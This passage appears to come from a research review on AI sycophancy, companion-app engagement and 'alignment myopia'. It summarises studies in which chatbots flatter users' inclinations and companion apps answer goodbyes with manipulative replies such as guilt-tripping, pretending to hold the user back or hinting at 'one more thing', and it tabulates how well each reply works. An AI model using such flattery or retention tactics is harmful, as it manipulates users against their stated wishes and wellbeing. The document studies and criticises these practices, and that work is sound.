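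People's preferences also depend on how the question is worded. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), a study of how people use AI for subjective personal questions, compared a model's original answers with those of a version given further training. People preferred the original when asked only about their immediate preference. When asked to consider self-discovery, they chose the retrained version more often, though not significantly more than half the time. Three weeks of conversations gave no evidence that flattery increased use of AI for such questions. Use rose significantly in the group with a flattering assistant and not in the group with a balanced one, but the difference between these trends was far from significant (p = 0.99).

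### When users don't want more flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found no sign that users always prefer more flattery. If they did, competition for returning users would make assistants steadily more sycophantic. The study's 1,500 participants made decisions such as how to invest money, how much to give a stranger and what to forecast for the stock market. Each said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after talking to a chatbot.

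The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's first inclination. For a more sycophantic version, the share was 77%. People found this version slightly less useful and less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot for a later decision. That difference is only weakly significant, but the choice had consequences because the researchers carried it out for some participants. Switching from GPT-4o to the newer GPT-5.2 had a larger effect, raising the share who wanted the same chatbot again by 5.6 points.

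People in this experiment were also more likely to ask for AI help with complex tasks and with tasks that had a correct answer. On tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot reduced their errors by 0.12 standard deviations. It also narrowed the gap between people who initially leaned in opposite directions by about a fifth, although 82% of the experts Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected the gap to widen. How much people wanted to use an assistant again seems to have matched how useful it was fairly well in this experiment.

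These results are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues. People may prefer an assistant that is mildly on their side to one that criticises them or one that agrees with everything. A company that maximised return visits would then settle on moderate flattery, which could still be more than is good for its users. Conlon and Schwardmann tested 102 other models from 17 companies and found that all raised more supporting than opposing considerations, with no significant trend since 2024. They suggest that companies may already have matched the level users prefer.

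The two experiments also covered different kinds of decision. Someone choosing investments has reason to want accurate information, while someone who has just fallen out with a friend may mainly want comfort. Return visits could therefore be a reasonable guide to an assistant's value for investment questions but a poor one for questions about friendships, and a single return rate for the whole service would mix the two.

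### Assistants that delay a goodbye

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer friendship or romance more than help with tasks. Many of their users say goodbye before leaving, so the app can detect when a visit is about to end. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how six apps respond. They had a language model play the user in 200 short conversations with each app, all ending in a farewell. Five of the apps replied manipulatively to an average of 37% of the farewells, for instance by making the user feel guilty or pretending to grab their arm. The sixth, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never did.

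To test whether such replies work, the researchers asked 1,161 people to chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion gave one of six replies, and people could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 others read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app, from 0 to 100.

| Companion's reply to the goodbye | Extra time, in seconds | Extra messages | Intention to quit |
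|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to tell the user | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Pretends to hold the user back | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Begs the user not to leave because it needs them | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer, but not through enjoyment. The hint kept them by making them curious, while other replies also provoked anger, and many people wrote back to be polite or to object. In three quarters of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, the person said again that they meant to leave. This comes close to directly measuring the overrun in the session model, since these people had already said they were finished.

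The last column suggests that the risk of losing users would deter a company from only the crudest of these tricks. Begging and pretend restraint made people much more likely to say they would quit, but the hint, which extended conversations the most, made no significant difference. A company that rejected every change that raised churn might still adopt the hint. But De Freitas and colleagues measured intentions after a single exchange, and users might tire of a companion that always had one more thing to say.

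### Wanting an assistant without liking it

Psychologists distinguish *liking*, the pleasure people get from something, from *wanting*, their desire for more of it. The two usually go together, but in addiction people can want something more while enjoying it less. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI model that behaves like a friend can separate wanting from liking.

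They worked with an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, and found a pattern in its internal activity that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user, for example through humour, simulated emotion and personal disclosures. They could then adjust this behaviour by adding a multiple of the pattern:

new activity = usual activity + λ × pattern

A positive λ made the model warmer and a negative one made it more formal. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions, with λ between −1 and +1, and asked them to talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

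After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings had fallen for the warm versions and risen for the cold ones. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed at any stage. A company that chose between versions after one conversation would overestimate how much people would enjoy the warmer one a month later.

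Signs of wanting, by contrast, increased. People who used warm versions felt 6 points sadder on average when conversations ended, and this difference grew over the month. They also became more interested in seeking AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues then classified each person by how their liking and wanting had changed.

| | Liked the AI more over time | Liked it less over time |
|---|---|---|
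| Wanted it more over time | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| Did not want it more over time | 13.8% | 18.1% |

Wanting the AI and liking it tended to move together. About 68% of people wanted the AI more and 41% liked it less, so if the two changes were unrelated, 28% would show both, but the actual share was 23%. The table also includes people with the cold versions, and some of the changes are probably random.

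Comparing the randomly assigned groups gives better evidence of harm. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, about one additional person ended up wanting the AI more while liking it less. The figure was one in 11 when the researchers compared emotional conversations with a warm version to political conversations with a cold one. The effect seems to be real, but only for a minority of people.

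The experiment can't show how wanting affects return visits, because the participants had agreed to talk to the AI every weekday. It measured wanting by how sad participants felt when a conversation ended, and people may feel sad without going back. If wanting does bring people back, a company would see retention rise in this group but couldn't tell from its visit data that they were enjoying the service less.

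Liking and wanting both peaked at a moderate λ of about 0.5, and the most intense warmth put people off. The typical model released in 2025 was at about 0.3. The researchers tested 100 models and found that newer ones sought relationships more, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann found no recent rise in sycophancy. A model can presumably become friendlier without agreeing with people more.

### Whether repeated use helps

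Four weeks with a warm version of the AI had no detectable effect on people's emotional or social health compared with a cold one. The estimate for emotional health was zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations, so any average effect was probably small. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. The emotional-topics group was no worse off than a separate group who had spoken to the AI only once, while the politics group was better off. Kirk and colleagues didn't randomly assign people to the month-long and single-conversation studies, so this is only weak evidence that regular conversations about politics helped.

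De Freitas and colleagues cite further evidence of benefit from their earlier research, in which AI companions relieved loneliness by making people feel heard. But a more recent experiment found that people became less lonely when they stopped using AI. These findings could both be right if conversations with AI relieve loneliness that day but gradually replace time with friends.

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab have jointly studied emotional use of ChatGPT and concluded that both the model's behaviour and the user's can influence wellbeing. In a month-long study of 981 people, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst social and emotional outcomes on average, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Lonely people may use it more, so this doesn't prove that heavy use caused those outcomes, but it does mean a company can't assume its most frequent users are the ones it helps most.

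In November 2026, Denton and colleagues, most of them at Google, generalised from findings like these. They use the term *alignment myopia* for training AI on people's immediate preferences while paying too little attention to the consequences of long-term use. For example, a student may give a good rating to each answer from an assistant that finishes every exercise, then discover in the exam that they have learned little because they relied on it repeatedly.

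Denton and colleagues warn against counting return visits as a remedy, even though they also accumulate, because recommender systems have already tried this. Platforms that had relied on clicks turned to "long-term value", but mostly measured it by retention or sustained engagement, which can miss or even worsen problems such as addiction and weaker relationships. The student in the example will come back for every exercise, and will depend on the assistant more as the course gets harder.

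The paper presents no new data, so its case is only as strong as the research it reviews. Some of the wider harms it lists, such as damage to shared knowledge and collective memory, are largely speculative. Its narrower point about retention is better supported, because the experiments on flattery and companionship found that people's wish to continue a chat can grow without any matching benefit.

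Denton and colleagues want developers to measure how people's skills, relationships and independence change over months and years, and to use the results in training. They acknowledge that diaries and repeated surveys are difficult to run on a large scale, that many other things in a person's life affect the outcome, and that the results usually arrive after the company has finished building the model. In the meantime, a developer could do as Kirk and colleagues did and randomly assign people to different versions of an assistant for several weeks, asking about their wellbeing at the start and end.

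Someone also has to decide what counts as a benefit. OpenAI says that if a user asks whether to break up with their boyfriend, ChatGPT should help them think it through rather than give an answer. That may protect someone acting in anger, but it could frustrate someone who has thought about it for six months and wants a blunt opinion. Denton and colleagues recognise this risk of paternalism. They would keep users' immediate preferences as one aim among several, and ask developers to state whose welfare they are pursuing, over what period and by which values.
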